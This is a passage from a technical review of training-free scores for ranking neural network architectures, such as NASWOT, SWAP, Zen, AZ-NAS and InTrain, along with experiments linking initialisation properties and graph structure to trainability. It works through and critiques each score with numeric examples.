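and prove that each of the other three scores is, with high probability, at most a constant times $T$. For the gradient norm, the reason is simple. An image's loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and the theorem assumes that this derivative is at most some constant $b$. The length of an average is at most the average length, which is at most the root mean square length. The gradient norm is therefore at most $b\,T$.

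An upper bound doesn't determine a ranking, however, because a network can have a large trace and a small gradient norm if the gradients of different images cancel. Shu, Dai and colleagues infer from the theorem that the scores should rank networks similarly. They also found experimentally that any two of the scores are highly correlated, which is better evidence.

Their definitions also differ from the earlier ones. For GraSP, they take the absolute value of the total, so strongly negative totals count as good. For SNIP, they take the absolute value after adding up all the weights' terms, so positive and negative terms cancel. In a layered ReLU network without biases, each layer's SNIP total equals the output times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, so the totals are the same for every layer, as they are for Synflow. This version of SNIP is therefore the number of layers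 multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the outputs, and it contains no further information about the gradients.

The second theorem bounds the error on new data. If $s$ is any of the four scores,

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + O(\kappa/s)$$

When all networks reach zero training error and have similarly small condition numbers, a higher score gives a better guarantee. This is the most direct theoretical argument that a gradient score could predict accuracy as well as trainability.

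The theorem applies to layered networks of equal width with a single output, trained on squared error, when the width is large enough and the learning rate small enough. Shu, Dai and colleagues expect the result to extend to complex architectures, because others have proved similar NTK results for almost any wiring. The theorem also requires the labels, the initial outputs and the smallest eigenvalue to lie between 0 and 1. Networks with exploding outputs generally violate this condition, so the theorem can't justify their high scores. Because the trace adds up a squared derivative for every weight, adding weights can improve the bound.

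For networks that don't reach zero training error, Shu, Dai and colleagues replace the training error with a term proportional to

$$\big(N - \eta s^2/C_0\big)^{2t}$$

where $t$ is the training time and $C_0$ is a constant. They argue that a higher score makes this term fall faster, up to a limit beyond which convergence gets worse. As printed, the term shrinks with time only if $\eta s^2/C_0$ is within 1 of $N$. With 50,000 training images, that is an extremely narrow range, and outside it the bound grows without limit. The formula is therefore weak support for ranking networks that differ widely in their scores.

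### Gradient energy

Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, offers a way to connect gradients and loss that doesn't require an infinitely wide network or a fixed kernel. Gradient energy is the mean squared gradient norm over individual images. The structure matrix of an image $x$ is

$$A_x = \nabla_\theta f(x)\,\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}$$

It has one row for each output and is the part of the NTK that compares an image with itself. If $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of these matrices over the dataset, then for squared error

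$$\frac{\text{gradient energy}}{2\lambda_{\max}} \le \text{loss} \le \frac{\text{gradient energy}}{2\lambda_{\min}}$$

This follows from the chain rule. For an output error $e = f(x) - y$, the squared gradient norm is $e^\top A_x e$, which lies between $\lambda_{\min}\|e\|^2$ and $\lambda_{\max}\|e\|^2$. Qi proves similar bounds for other losses, including cross-entropy. As long as $\lambda_{\min}$ stays above zero, reducing the gradient energy to zero also reduces the training loss to zero.

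Qi's result is compatible with the gradient norm score, even though it makes a small gradient the goal, because it describes how a network's loss changes during training, while the score compares different networks before training. If the outputs all start near zero, every network has about the same initial loss, and differences in gradient energy come from the structure matrices. Rearranging the inequality shows that gradient energy divided by twice the loss lies between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$. A very low ratio therefore means that $\lambda_{\min}$ is small and the guarantee weak, while a high ratio means only that $\lambda_{\max}$ is large. This supports using gradient size to reject poor networks more than using it to choose the best one.

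There are two complications. Gradient energy averages the squared gradient norms of individual images, while the usual score takes the norm of the average gradient, which can be much smaller if the images' gradients point in different directions. $\lambda_{\min}$ must also stay above zero throughout training, which a measurement at initialisation can't guarantee.

Qi also bounds how far stochastic gradient descent can reduce the gradient energy. The bound is better when an update on one batch has little effect on the loss of the other images. It uses the absolute size of that effect, so helpful effects worsen the bound as well as harmful ones. GradAlign is based on nearly the opposite idea, that the gradients for different images should point in the same direction so that a step for one also helps the others. GradAlign's one-step argument is more relevant to how quickly the loss falls at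 the start.

Qi argues that the eigenvalues of $A_x$ decay exponentially with depth in plain networks and that skip connections prevent this. Qi infers the decay from the entries of each layer's derivative matrix, which are much smaller than 1 at initialisation. But the product of these matrices need not be small, because each unit sums many entries. With He initialisation, a wide ReLU network preserves the mean squared size of its gradients at any depth, so the decay occurs only if the initial weights are smaller than He initialisation makes them.

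## Scores computed from activations, and combined scores

A forward pass through an untrained network shows whether different images produce different activations. Scores that measure this require no gradients and usually no labels.

### NASWOT

For a fixed set of active ReLU units, meaning those that don't output zero, the whole network reduces to one linear function. All inputs that activate the same units therefore lie in one linear region. Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, argue that training will struggle to separate two images that activate nearly the same units. Their score, NASWOT, takes four steps:

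1. Pass one batch of images through the untrained network.
2. For each image, write 1 for every active ReLU unit and 0 for every inactive one. With $N_A$ units, this gives a binary code of length $N_A$.
3. For each pair of images, count the units on which their codes agree. This is $K_{ij} = N_A - d_H(c_i, c_j)$, where the Hamming distance $d_H$ is the number of positions at which the codes differ.
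4. Compute $\log|\det K|$. Higher is better.

Take four units and three images, two of cats and one of a truck, with codes 1100, 1110 and 0011. The cats agree on three units, the first cat and the truck on none, and the second cat and the truck on one:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det K = 24, \qquad \log 24 \approx 3.18$$

If both cats had the same code, the matrix would have two identical rows, so its determinant would be zero and the score would be minus infinity. A second network has codes 1111, 1000 and 0100. Pairs of these codes agree in 1, 1 and 2 positions, so the determinant is 44 and the score is 3.78.

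The second network scores higher, although the first seems a better start for telling cats from trucks because it keeps the cats together and separate from the truck. NASWOT doesn't use labels, so it can't take this into account. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) describes EPE-NAS, which uses labels and correlations both within and between classes.

The NASWOT score also depends on network size. The diagonal entries of $K$ all equal the number of ReLU units, so with 128 images, doubling the units while keeping the same share of agreements adds $128 \ln 2 \approx 89$ to the score. For comparison, lowering the agreement between every pair of images from 80% to 50% adds about 116. In NAS-Bench-201, every convolution has its own ReLU, so cells with more convolutions score higher at the same rate of agreement.

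Mellor and colleagues checked how stable the score is on ten NAS-Bench-201 architectures. Changing the batch of images or the random weights added some noise, but the better networks could still be distinguished. Replacing the images with Gaussian noise had little effect on the trend. They conclude that the score captures a property of the architecture rather than the data. The score is therefore of little help in choosing an architecture for a particular task.

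### Counting patterns and perturbing inputs

The simplest way to use the binary codes is to count how many different ones occur in a batch. This count can't exceed the number of images, and a network with many units usually reaches that limit, so most networks tie. SWAP avoids the limit by describing each unit instead of each image. A unit's pattern lists the images that activate it, and the score is the number of different patterns. *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends SWAP to transformers.

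In the first example network, the four units have the patterns 110, 110, 011 and 001, so SWAP is 3. The second network also gets 3, although NASWOT gives the two networks different scores. With 64 images there are $2^{64}$ possible patterns, so nearly every unit can have its own, and SWAP can come close to counting units. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SWAP favours large networks, and they offer a version that multiplies the score by a bell-shaped function of the parameter count, centred on a size that the user chooses. That version works well only if the user already knows roughly which size is best.

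The Zen score measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Zen-NAS*, compute it as follows:

1. Remove all skip connections and draw the weights from a standard Gaussian.
2. Feed in Gaussian noise $x$, then the slightly changed input $x + 0.01\,\epsilon$, and measure the average size $\Delta$ of the change in the final feature maps.
3. For each batch normalisation layer $i$, record the typical standard deviation $\bar\sigma_i$ by which it divides its input.
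4. Add everything up: $\text{Zen} = \log \Delta + \sum_i \log \bar\sigma_i$.

The last step restores the growth that batch normalisation cancels. Without it, the score of a two-layer network stayed almost constant when Lin and colleagues varied the hidden width from 2 to 60 channels.

Most of the Zen score comes from using standard Gaussian weights, which are far larger than those of any usual initialisation. A 3×3 convolution with 64 channels, followed by ReLU, multiplies the squared size of a small change by about $9 \cdot 64/2 = 288$, which adds 2.8 to the score. A 1×1 convolution adds 1.7. The score is therefore close to a sum of layer contributions that depend only on filter size and channel count. With He initialisation, a layer of constant width would add about zero, and the score would hardly distinguish 10 layers from 50.

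Lin and colleagues warn that the score isn't mathematically well defined on irregular search spaces, such as DARTS and the randomly wired networks of Xie and colleagues. One reason is that the fourth step adds up all the $\log \bar\sigma_i$, which is correct when every path passes through every normalisation layer. If a graph has three parallel branches with one normalisation layer each, every path passes through only one of those layers, so the sum includes three corrections instead of one.

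### Ranks, correlations and untrained accuracy

NEAR, from Husistein, Reiher and Eckhoff (2025), works with any activation function because it uses the activations themselves instead of on/off codes. For each layer, it collects the values for a set of inputs in a matrix, once before and once after the activation function. It then computes each matrix's effective rank. If $p_k$ are the singular values divided by their sum,

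$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.6, because most of the variation lies along one direction. The score is the sum over all layers, so wider and deeper networks can reach higher values.

Husistein and colleagues also used NEAR to compare initialisations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 47 classes of handwritten characters. The only complete failure, tanh with a plain uniform initialisation, had the lowest NEAR score, 9, and a test loss after training of 3.86, which is no better than guessing. With standard initialisations, tanh scored about 400 and reached a loss of 0.39. But three other activation functions scored only slightly higher than the failure, 13, with the uniform initialisation and still reached losses between 0.53 and 0.65. For one of them, Tanhshrink,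 the two standard initialisations scored 278 and 401 but gave almost identical losses.

*MeCo* (Jiang, Wang and Bie, 2023) uses the correlations between a layer's feature maps, the images that its channels produce. It takes the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which requires one input and one forward pass. Redundant channels push this eigenvalue towards zero. For example, two feature maps with correlation 0.9 give eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. The paper links the smallest eigenvalue to convergence speed and generalisation in very large networks, so its argument concerns trainability as well as the variety of the feature maps.

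However, the shape of a layer alone can determine the result. With one input, for example, the smallest eigenvalue for 64 feature maps of 8×8 pixels is always zero, because subtracting the mean leaves only 63 independent directions for the 64 maps.

*Trainless Model Performance Estimation Based on Random Weights Initialisations* (Gracheva, 2021) scores a network by how much its accuracy before training varies across 100 draws of the weights, measured on the same labelled batch. The score is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of these accuracies divided by their mean, and lower is better. Gracheva tested it on 144 small networks trained on 200 MNIST images, each at its best of six learning rates. Networks with a low score tended to do well after training, but mean accuracy before training had no clear relationship with accuracy after training. The score also had no significant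 correlation with parameter count, which is unusual among training-free scores.

Gracheva concludes that a good architecture is stable across initialisations. What the number measures is less clear, as three imaginary untrained networks with ten classes and a random batch of 256 images show:

| Untrained behaviour | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Guesses independently for each image | about 19% |
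| Puts every image in the same random class | about 19% |
| Groups the images perfectly, but gives each group a random label | about 95% |

The third network has already learned the hardest part of the task, yet it gets by far the worst score. The second scores as well as the first even though it has lost all information about its input. The MNIST result may therefore depend on the search space containing few networks like the second or third.

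### Expressivity without trainability

NASWOT, Zen, SWAP and NEAR mainly measure expressivity. Lin and colleagues say this of Zen, which uses gradients with respect to the input, whereas most gradient scores use them with respect to the weights. Husistein and colleagues likewise say that NEAR measures a network's capacity but not its training dynamics.

In a ReLU network without biases, NASWOT, SWAP, NEAR and MeCo can be the same whether the signals keep their size or explode. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the signal grow by an extra factor of ten in every layer, but it keeps the sign of every pre-activation, so the codes stay the same, and so do the NASWOT and SWAP scores computed from them. NEAR and MeCo don't change either, because both divide out the size of the activations. Batch normalisation makes this less of a problem in the standard benchmarks, but a randomly wired network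 without normalisation could fail because its signals explode.

A trainability score such as GradAlign can be high for a network that barely distinguishes between its input images. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* states that high performance requires both a sufficiently complex function and effective training by gradient descent. Multiplying measurements of the two, or ranking networks strictly on both, captures this better than either measurement alone.

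### AZ-NAS

Lee and Ham (2024) combine four scores in *AZ-NAS*. They treat the network as a sequence of blocks, such as the cells of NAS-Bench-201, and need one forward and one backward pass on random input to compute the scores.

A block's **expressivity** is the entropy of the eigenvalues of its feature covariance matrix, normalized to sum to 1. It is highest when the features vary equally in all directions. The network's score is the sum of its blocks' scores.

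**Progressivity** is the smallest increase in this entropy from one block to the next. When neighbouring blocks have equal width, the entropy can rise only slightly, so the score mainly detects blocks where the entropy falls.

**Trainability** depends on the Jacobian of each block, taken from its input to its output. Lee and Ham approximate the block as a single linear map and estimate the matrix by sending random vectors of +1s and −1s backwards through it. The spectral norm $\sigma_l$ is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector. With $L$ blocks, the score is

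$$s^{\mathcal T} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L}\Big(2 - \sigma_l - \frac{1}{\sigma_l}\Big)$$

A block with $\sigma_l = 1$ contributes 0, the maximum. Doubling and halving both contribute −0.5.

**Complexity** is the number of arithmetic operations, so AZ-NAS includes the size baseline as one of its ingredients.

The trainability score suits irregular wiring because it covers all the paths through a block at once, including those without weights. For example, the NAS-Bench-201 cell made only of copies multiplies its input by four, so it adds −2.25 to the score. Scores based on weight gradients cannot be computed inside that cell because it has no weights.

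The target of 1 is questionable for random weights, though. A large square Gaussian matrix that preserves the average length of a vector has a spectral norm of about 2. Scaling the matrix to bring its norm down to 1 would halve typical signals at every step. The score peaks at the right place for maps that stretch all directions equally, but random layers don't do this.

### Merging scores by rank

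The four numbers have different units, so Lee and Ham convert each into a rank among the $m$ candidates, with the best network ranked $m$. The usual next step is to add up the ranks, as TE-NAS does for its two scores. AZ-NAS adds up their logarithms instead:

$$s^{\text{AZ}} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \log \frac{\text{rank}_k}{m}$$

Suppose there are 100 candidates, and 100 is the best rank. Network A ranks 100, 100, 100 and 10 on the four scores, and network B ranks 75 on all of them. A has the higher sum, 310 against 300. If we instead divide each rank by 100 and add the natural logarithms, A gets −2.3 and B gets −1.2, so B places higher. The logarithms make one very poor rank count heavily, which makes sense if that rank is a sign that the network won't train.

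Ranking also discards information. A network with exploding gradients may rank just one place below a network with a mild problem. And a merged score has no meaning for a network on its own, because it depends on the other candidates.

Merging helps only if the scores make different mistakes. If two standardised scores each have correlation $r$ with accuracy and correlation $s$ with each other, their average has correlation

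$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s}}$$

with accuracy. For $r = 0.6$, two scores with $s = 0.9$ reach only 0.62 together, while two with $s = 0.2$ reach 0.77. The gradient norm, SNIP and GraSP are highly correlated, so averaging them mostly repeats the same measurement.

Lee and Ham's results on NAS-Bench-201 follow this pattern. On its reduced ImageNet, expressivity alone has a Kendall's tau of 0.506 with accuracy. Adding a second score has these effects:

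| Added score | Tau with accuracy, alone | Tau with expressivity | Tau with accuracy, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressivity | 0.489 | 0.60 | 0.547 |
| Complexity | 0.517 | 0.44 | 0.601 |
| Trainability | 0.407 | 0.17 | 0.639 |

Trainability is the weakest score alone but the most useful one to add to the others. Adding progressivity to the other three scores raises tau only from 0.708 to 0.710. How much a score adds depends on its own strength as well as its independence from the others. On CIFAR-10, adding complexity to expressivity gives a higher tau than adding trainability (0.674 against 0.635), because trainability alone is much weaker there. Summing the logarithms of the ranks instead of the ranks themselves raises tau from 0.663 to 0.710 for all four scores on the reduced ImageNet.

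### L-SWAG and a counterexample

Casarin, Escalera and Lanz (2025), in *L-SWAG*, multiply a gradient score by an activation score. The gradient part modifies ZiCo, and the activation part is a SWAP count $\Psi$ over selected layers:

$$\text{L-SWAG} = \Psi \cdot \sum_{l=\hat l}^{\hat L} \log \sum_{w \in \text{layer } l} \frac{1}{\text{std}\,|g_w|}$$

They choose the layers $\hat l$ to $\hat L$ separately for each benchmark by looking for the depths at which the gradients of 1,000 untrained networks vary most.

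ZiCo has the mean gradient where L-SWAG has a 1. Casarin and colleagues defend the change with a corrected version of ZiCo's bound for linear regression:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{N}{2}\sum_j \Big[\sigma_j^2 + (N\eta - 1)^2 \mu_j^2\Big]$$

In this form of the bound, a larger mean $\mu_j$ never lowers the bound, so they drop the mean from the score. But this form only rearranges the earlier one, which seemed to favour a large mean. A larger mean leaves less variation and a lower bound if the initial loss is fixed, but only implies a larger initial loss if the variation is fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the mean belongs in the score.

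Unlike ZiCo, L-SWAG also changes when gradients are rescaled, because it drops the mean gradient. Its gradient part rises by 2.3 for each layer whose gradients shrink tenfold, so a network with vanishing gradients can score well.

Casarin and colleagues also propose LIBRA, which picks three existing scores for each benchmark. The first has the highest known correlation with accuracy. The second is whichever of the nearly as good scores adds the least information about accuracy to the first. The third is the score that correlates with parameter count most nearly as accuracy does. Making these choices requires the accuracies of trained networks, so LIBRA is training-free only when such data already exist for a similar search space.

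The second choice seems to contradict the case for complementary scores. On the reduced ImageNet of NAS-Bench-201, the pair with the least added information reached a Spearman's rho of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the pair with the most. The two findings may be compatible, because information gain reflects any relationship with accuracy, including one where accuracy peaks at middling values, while adding ranks can only use a relationship that runs in one direction. Casarin and colleagues call their motivation largely heuristic.

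### InTrain

In *InTrain* (June 2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues aim to replace such collections of scores with a single quantity, which they call intrinsic trainability. They describe it as an architectural invariant, independent of the training procedure. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass on 64 images of Gaussian noise with random labels.

The forward part uses the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a layer's activations really occupy. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance between the layer's channels,

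$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \text{PR}_l$$

Four equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 4, and eigenvalues of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.9. The geometric capacity $\gamma$ sums the logarithms over all $L$ layers, on the grounds that one collapsed layer restricts every layer after it.

The backward part is called gradient health:

$$h_i = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{\text{std}(g_i)}{\max|g_i| + 10^{-10}}\Big), \qquad o = \sum_i h_i$$

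Zhou and colleagues describe the sum as running over the network's parameters. A single weight has only one gradient, however, whose standard deviation is zero, so $g_i$ must be the gradient of a whole array of weights, such as one layer's filters. The final score is

$$I = \frac{\gamma\,(1 + o)}{\log(L + 1)}$$

The formula doesn't fully capture the idea behind the product, which is that capacity is useless without stable gradients and vice versa. When $o = 0$, the factor $1 + o$ is 1, so the network keeps its full capacity score.

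Gradient health has a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues want it to detect vanishing and exploding gradients, but multiplying all of a layer's gradients by a thousand leaves the ratio unchanged. Scale affects it only when gradients are near $10^{-10}$. The ratio does fall as the number of weights grows, because the maximum of more random numbers tends to be larger. For Gaussian gradients, it is about 0.33 for a layer of 256 weights and 0.23 for one of 36,864. The upper limit of 1 has no effect, since a standard deviation can't exceed the largest absolute value.

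The claim of invariance also fails when only depth changes. Suppose two networks have statistically identical layers, each with the same participation ratio and a gradient health of 0.25, but one network has 10 layers and the other has 50. Because $\gamma$ and $o$ are both sums over layers, $\gamma$ is 5 times as large in the deeper network, and $1 + o$ is 13.5 instead of 3.5. Dividing by $\log(L+1)$ removes only a factor of 1.6, so the deeper network scores about 12 times as high, although Zhou and colleagues list fair comparison across depths as their first design principle. The score also depends on the initialisation and the input. Zhou and colleagues themselves report that an input of all ones makes the covariances degenerate.

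InTrain measures more than network size, since its tau on NAS-Bench-101 is 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the number of arithmetic operations. On CIFAR-10 in NAS-Bench-201, the gap is smaller, at 0.67 against 0.62. Each of InTrain's two parts alone scores close to that baseline, with 0.61 for the participation ratio and 0.63 for gradient health.

Adding the two parts gives 0.59, and multiplying them gives 0.67. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that capacity and gradient stability depend on each other. But ranking networks by a product is the same as ranking them by a sum of logarithms, so the improvement could simply come from putting two numbers with different ranges on a comparable scale, as merging by rank does.

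## Experiments that train networks chosen to differ at initialisation

The most direct way to test the theory is to build networks that differ in a known property at initialisation, train them and compare the results. Most such experiments measure how soon learning starts or how fast the training error falls, and fewer measure final accuracy.

### The depth at which training fails

Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 over a grid of depths and weight variances. If the depth scale $\xi$ controls training, the greatest trainable depth should be the same multiple of $\xi$ at every weight variance. It was about $6\xi$ on both datasets.

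For a tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05, a weight variance of 1.0 gives $\chi \approx 0.76$ and a depth scale $\xi$ of 3.6 layers, so training should fail beyond about $6\xi$, or 22 layers. A weight variance of 1.5 raises the depth scale to 16 layers and the limit to about 95. At the boundary, near a weight variance of 1.76, the predicted limit disappears. At a depth of $6\xi$, the gap between two images' correlation and its final value has shrunk to about 0.25% of its initial size, so gradient descent can evidently work with a very faint signal.

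A network's position along the boundary also affects training. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) reports that, in tanh networks, saturation of the tanh function starts to slow training beyond a certain point along the boundary.

Caesar compared an initialisation placed on the corrected boundary with the standard rules, in networks of width 64 trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Networks that started on the boundary were slightly more accurate when shallow and much more accurate when deep, where most of the standard rules failed. They also needed fewer training steps. The new initialisation still matched or beat the standard rules after Caesar tuned their weight scale.

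### Activation length and the start of learning

Hanin and Rolnick counted how many passes through MNIST a ReLU network needs to reach 20% test accuracy, twice the accuracy of random guessing. They trained every network at a learning rate of 0.01 for up to 100 passes, or about 5,900 weight updates.

To test failure mode 1, they compared common initialisations in networks as wide as they were deep, with five runs for each setting. Initialisations that keep the mean activation length constant let learning start quickly, even at 100 layers. The others did worse as depth increased. For example, two popular rules, LeCun and Glorot, give these networks half the variance that ReLU needs, so after 50 layers the mean activation length is about $10^{-15}$ of its initial value.

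With the right variance, a 100-layer network started learning sooner than a 10-layer one. But the deeper network was also ten times as wide, so this doesn't show that depth helps. The sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths was about 1 in both networks, which explains why the deeper one wasn't slower but not why it was faster.

To test failure mode 2, they used He initialisation throughout and varied the widths, with 100 runs at each depth:

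| Widths of the layers | Reciprocal-width sum for 30 layers | Weights per layer, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating 30 and 10 | 2.0 | 300 |
| First half 30, second half 10 | 2.0 | 500 |
| First half 10, second half 30 | 2.0 | 500 |
| All 15 | 2.0 | 225 |
| All 20 | 1.5 | 400 |

At any given depth, the four patterns with the same sum started learning at about the same time, and the networks of constant width 20 started sooner. Size can't explain the difference, because the patterns that mix widths of 30 and 10 have as many units as the constant-width networks, and two of them have more weights, yet they started later. When Hanin and Rolnick plotted the starting times against the sum instead of the depth, the results for all five patterns nearly coincided.

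This is strong evidence that the sum predicts when learning starts, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. Fluctuations in activation length and in gradient size both grow with the sum, so either could cause the delay. The networks are also far narrower than ordinary image classifiers.

Hanin and Rolnick also trained residual networks whose modules were single layers of five units, again with 100 runs per setting. Networks whose module scales kept the signal from growing started learning sooner, and the output length at initialisation predicted well the order in which the networks started learning.

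### Three graphs with equal numbers of weights

Chen and colleagues trained the chain, parallel and mixed graphs with 1,024 units per layer, three times each on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used plain gradient descent on batches of 128 images at a learning rate of 0.00001, without momentum or weight decay. Training accuracy rose in the predicted order, except that on CIFAR-10 the chain slightly overtook the parallel graph by the end.

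The reversal is consistent with the theorem, because a bound on the speed of convergence doesn't determine which network is ahead when training stops. It also fits the later experiment with 729 four-node networks, in which deeper graphs tended to end with a lower training loss.

A bigger concern is that the mixed and parallel graphs also have larger outputs, which alone would speed up their training at a shared learning rate. Dividing the outputs by 2 and $\sqrt{3}$ respectively, or tuning the learning rate for each graph, would separate the effect of output size from that of similarity between inputs. Chen and colleagues did neither, so the experiment supports the predicted order but does not show that this similarity causes it.

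They also compared effective depth and effective width with final accuracy, using networks that others had already trained. To limit differences in size, they kept only NAS-Bench-201 cells with exactly three convolutions, which leaves 4,320 of the 15,625. From a collection drawn from five larger search spaces, they kept cells with five convolutions. In both cases, the networks with extreme depth or width did badly and varied more in accuracy. The convergence bound favours wide, shallow graphs, so it would not have predicted the poor results of the widest ones. The control for size is incomplete because it counts 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions alike.

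### Random skip connections and NN-Mass

In *How does topology influence gradient propagation and model performance of deep networks*, Bhardwaj, Li and Marculescu varied the wiring of ordinary layered networks by adding random skip connections. Each layer receives the whole output of the previous layer, concatenated with the outputs of up to $t$ randomly chosen units from earlier layers.

For $d$ layers of $w$ units, the density $\rho$ is the number of skip connections divided by the largest possible number. NN-Mass is the density multiplied by the number of units:

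$$m = w\,d\,\rho = \frac{2d}{(d-1)(d-2)} \sum_{i=2}^{d-1} \min\big(w(i-1),\, t\big)$$

When $t$ is no larger than $w$, this simplifies to $2td/(d-1)$. With $t = 8$ and 8 units per layer, NN-Mass is 17.1 for a 16-layer network and 16.5 for a 32-layer network. NN-Mass is therefore close to twice the number of skip inputs per layer, and depth barely affects it.

A network's width $w$ and mass $m$ are linked to its gradients through layer size, since an average layer has about $w + m/2$ inputs and $w$ outputs. For linear networks, Bhardwaj and colleagues bound the mean singular value of a layer's derivative matrix, which measures how much the layer stretches a signal. The bound depends on width, mass and weight variance, but not on depth. They infer that networks with equal width and mass have similar gradient flow.

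That inference is weaker than the bound. Two networks can have identical layers and still pass on very different gradients if one has more layers. A factor of 0.9 per layer leaves 19% of a signal after 16 layers and 3% after 32. In the experiments, all networks without skip connections had a mass of zero, yet those with 16 or 20 layers formed one cluster in test accuracy and those with 24 to 32 layers formed another.

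The measure predicted performance much better in networks with skip connections. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained networks of 8 units per layer on MNIST, with five random seeds each. A linear fit to the logarithm of NN-Mass explained 85% of the variance in test accuracy, compared with 19% for the logarithm of the parameter count. A 24-layer and a 32-layer network with similar NN-Mass had nearly identical training curves. A 16-layer network with about as many parameters but a higher NN-Mass trained faster.

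These networks are so narrow that the reciprocal-width sum is between 2 and 4, a range in which plain networks should be hard to train. Skip connections may matter less in wider networks. But the pattern also appeared in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with three runs each. At one width setting, NN-Mass explained 84% of the variance in accuracy and parameter count explained 76%. At a larger width, NN-Mass explained 90% and parameter count only 14%.

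Parameter count is a weak baseline here because each comparison fixes the width, so the count varies only with depth and skip connections. Bhardwaj and colleagues' practical result is more persuasive. They used NN-Mass to choose a smaller network before training, and it reached 96.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 3.8 million parameters, compared with 97.0% for a hand-designed network with 11.9 million.

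### The nonlinearity coefficient

Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, sampled 750 fully connected architectures that differed in depth, weight and bias scale, activation function, normalisation and skip connections. They sampled 250 each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and waveform-noise, a public dataset often used to test fully connected networks.

Before training, they computed the nonlinearity coefficient (NLC) of each network $f$:

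$$\text{NLC} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{Tr}\big(J(x)\, \mathrm{Cov}_x\, J(x)^{\top}\big)}{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathrm{Cov}_f\big)}}$$

Here $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and $\mathrm{Cov}_x$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_f$ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs over the dataset. The numerator measures how much the outputs would vary if the network kept its local slope across the whole dataset, and the denominator measures how much they actually vary. A linear network has an NLC of 1. The function $\sin(3x)$, with standard Gaussian inputs, has an NLC of 3 because the curve repeatedly rises and falls.

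Philipp and Carbonell trained every architecture at 40 learning rates and kept the run with the lowest validation error. The lowest test errors occurred only when the initial NLC was between about 1 and 3, and the best achievable error rose as the NLC moved further from that range. The pattern was similar on all three datasets and persisted when they retrained the waveform-noise networks with a different optimiser, Adam. Because they tuned the learning rate for each network, a shared rate that suited only some networks can't explain the result.

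In networks with batch normalisation, the NLC grows by a roughly constant factor per layer, 1.21 for ReLU. This growth rate predicts an NLC of 9,793 for a network with 48 ReLU layers, and the measured value was 7,376. By the same rule, the NLC passes 5 after about eight ReLU layers or about twenty tanh layers. Networks with skip connections tended to have a lower NLC, and a lower test error at the same NLC.

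The NLC can reveal problems that gradient size does not. In He-initialised ReLU networks without normalisation, gradient size stayed stable as depth increased, but the NLC and test error both rose.

Some networks with a very high NLC still reached zero training error, although Schoenholz and colleagues had found that networks very sensitive to their input could not be trained. Philipp and Carbonell attribute the difference to their wide search over learning rates and their use of 64-bit arithmetic. One network needed a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-19}$. The depth limit on the chaotic side therefore seems to depend partly on how the networks are trained. The high-NLC networks that reached zero training error generalised very badly, which agrees with the calculations of Xiao and colleagues for the chaotic phase.

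Failure on the ordered side looks more fundamental. Philipp and Carbonell also measured output bias, the typical size of the output divided by how much it varies between inputs. Deep ordered networks have a high output bias because they give almost the same output for every input. Unlike a high NLC, a high output bias always prevented the network from fitting its training data.

Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, extended the work to convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The best networks all started with an NLC between 1 and 5, but many networks in that range did worse, and some did no better than guessing. Values close to 1 sometimes led to underfitting. Philipp could not narrow the range because different types of architecture needed different values. The NLC is therefore useful for discarding networks, but not for choosing the best of the rest.

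These are correlations across architectures that differ in many ways, so the cause could be some other property that varies with the NLC. Philipp's method for adjusting a network's NLC by modifying its activation functions provides better evidence, because it leaves most of the design unchanged. It often greatly reduced the test error of poor architectures. However, the method also keeps activations moderate in size and centred near zero, which may explain some of the improvement.

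### What graph structure alone predicts

Graph statistics take even less computation because they require neither weights nor data. Janik and Nowak trained 475 networks with 30 nodes and 545 with 60 nodes on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs each. They drew five graphs from each generator setting and gave every network about 853,000 parameters.

Combining their 54 graph properties predicted accuracy better than using any one of them. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was trained on 300 networks and explained 75% of the variance in accuracy on 245 others. But the accuracies were averages over the graphs from each setting, so the forest mainly learned to distinguish between settings. Some Watts-Strogatz networks ranked highly while others from the same setting did badly.

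The criterion based on elongation and the absence of single-connection joins is similarly limited, because only about one in six of the graphs that meet it is in the top 50, compared with one in twenty for the whole collection. It is more reliable for avoiding failures, since none of the worst 50 graphs meet it.

The path-based theory did poorly here. Its convergence bound should favour fully connected DAGs, because they have the largest possible number of paths, but these graphs had fairly low accuracy. Batch normalisation and the shortcut inside each node may already solve the problems that extra paths would relieve.

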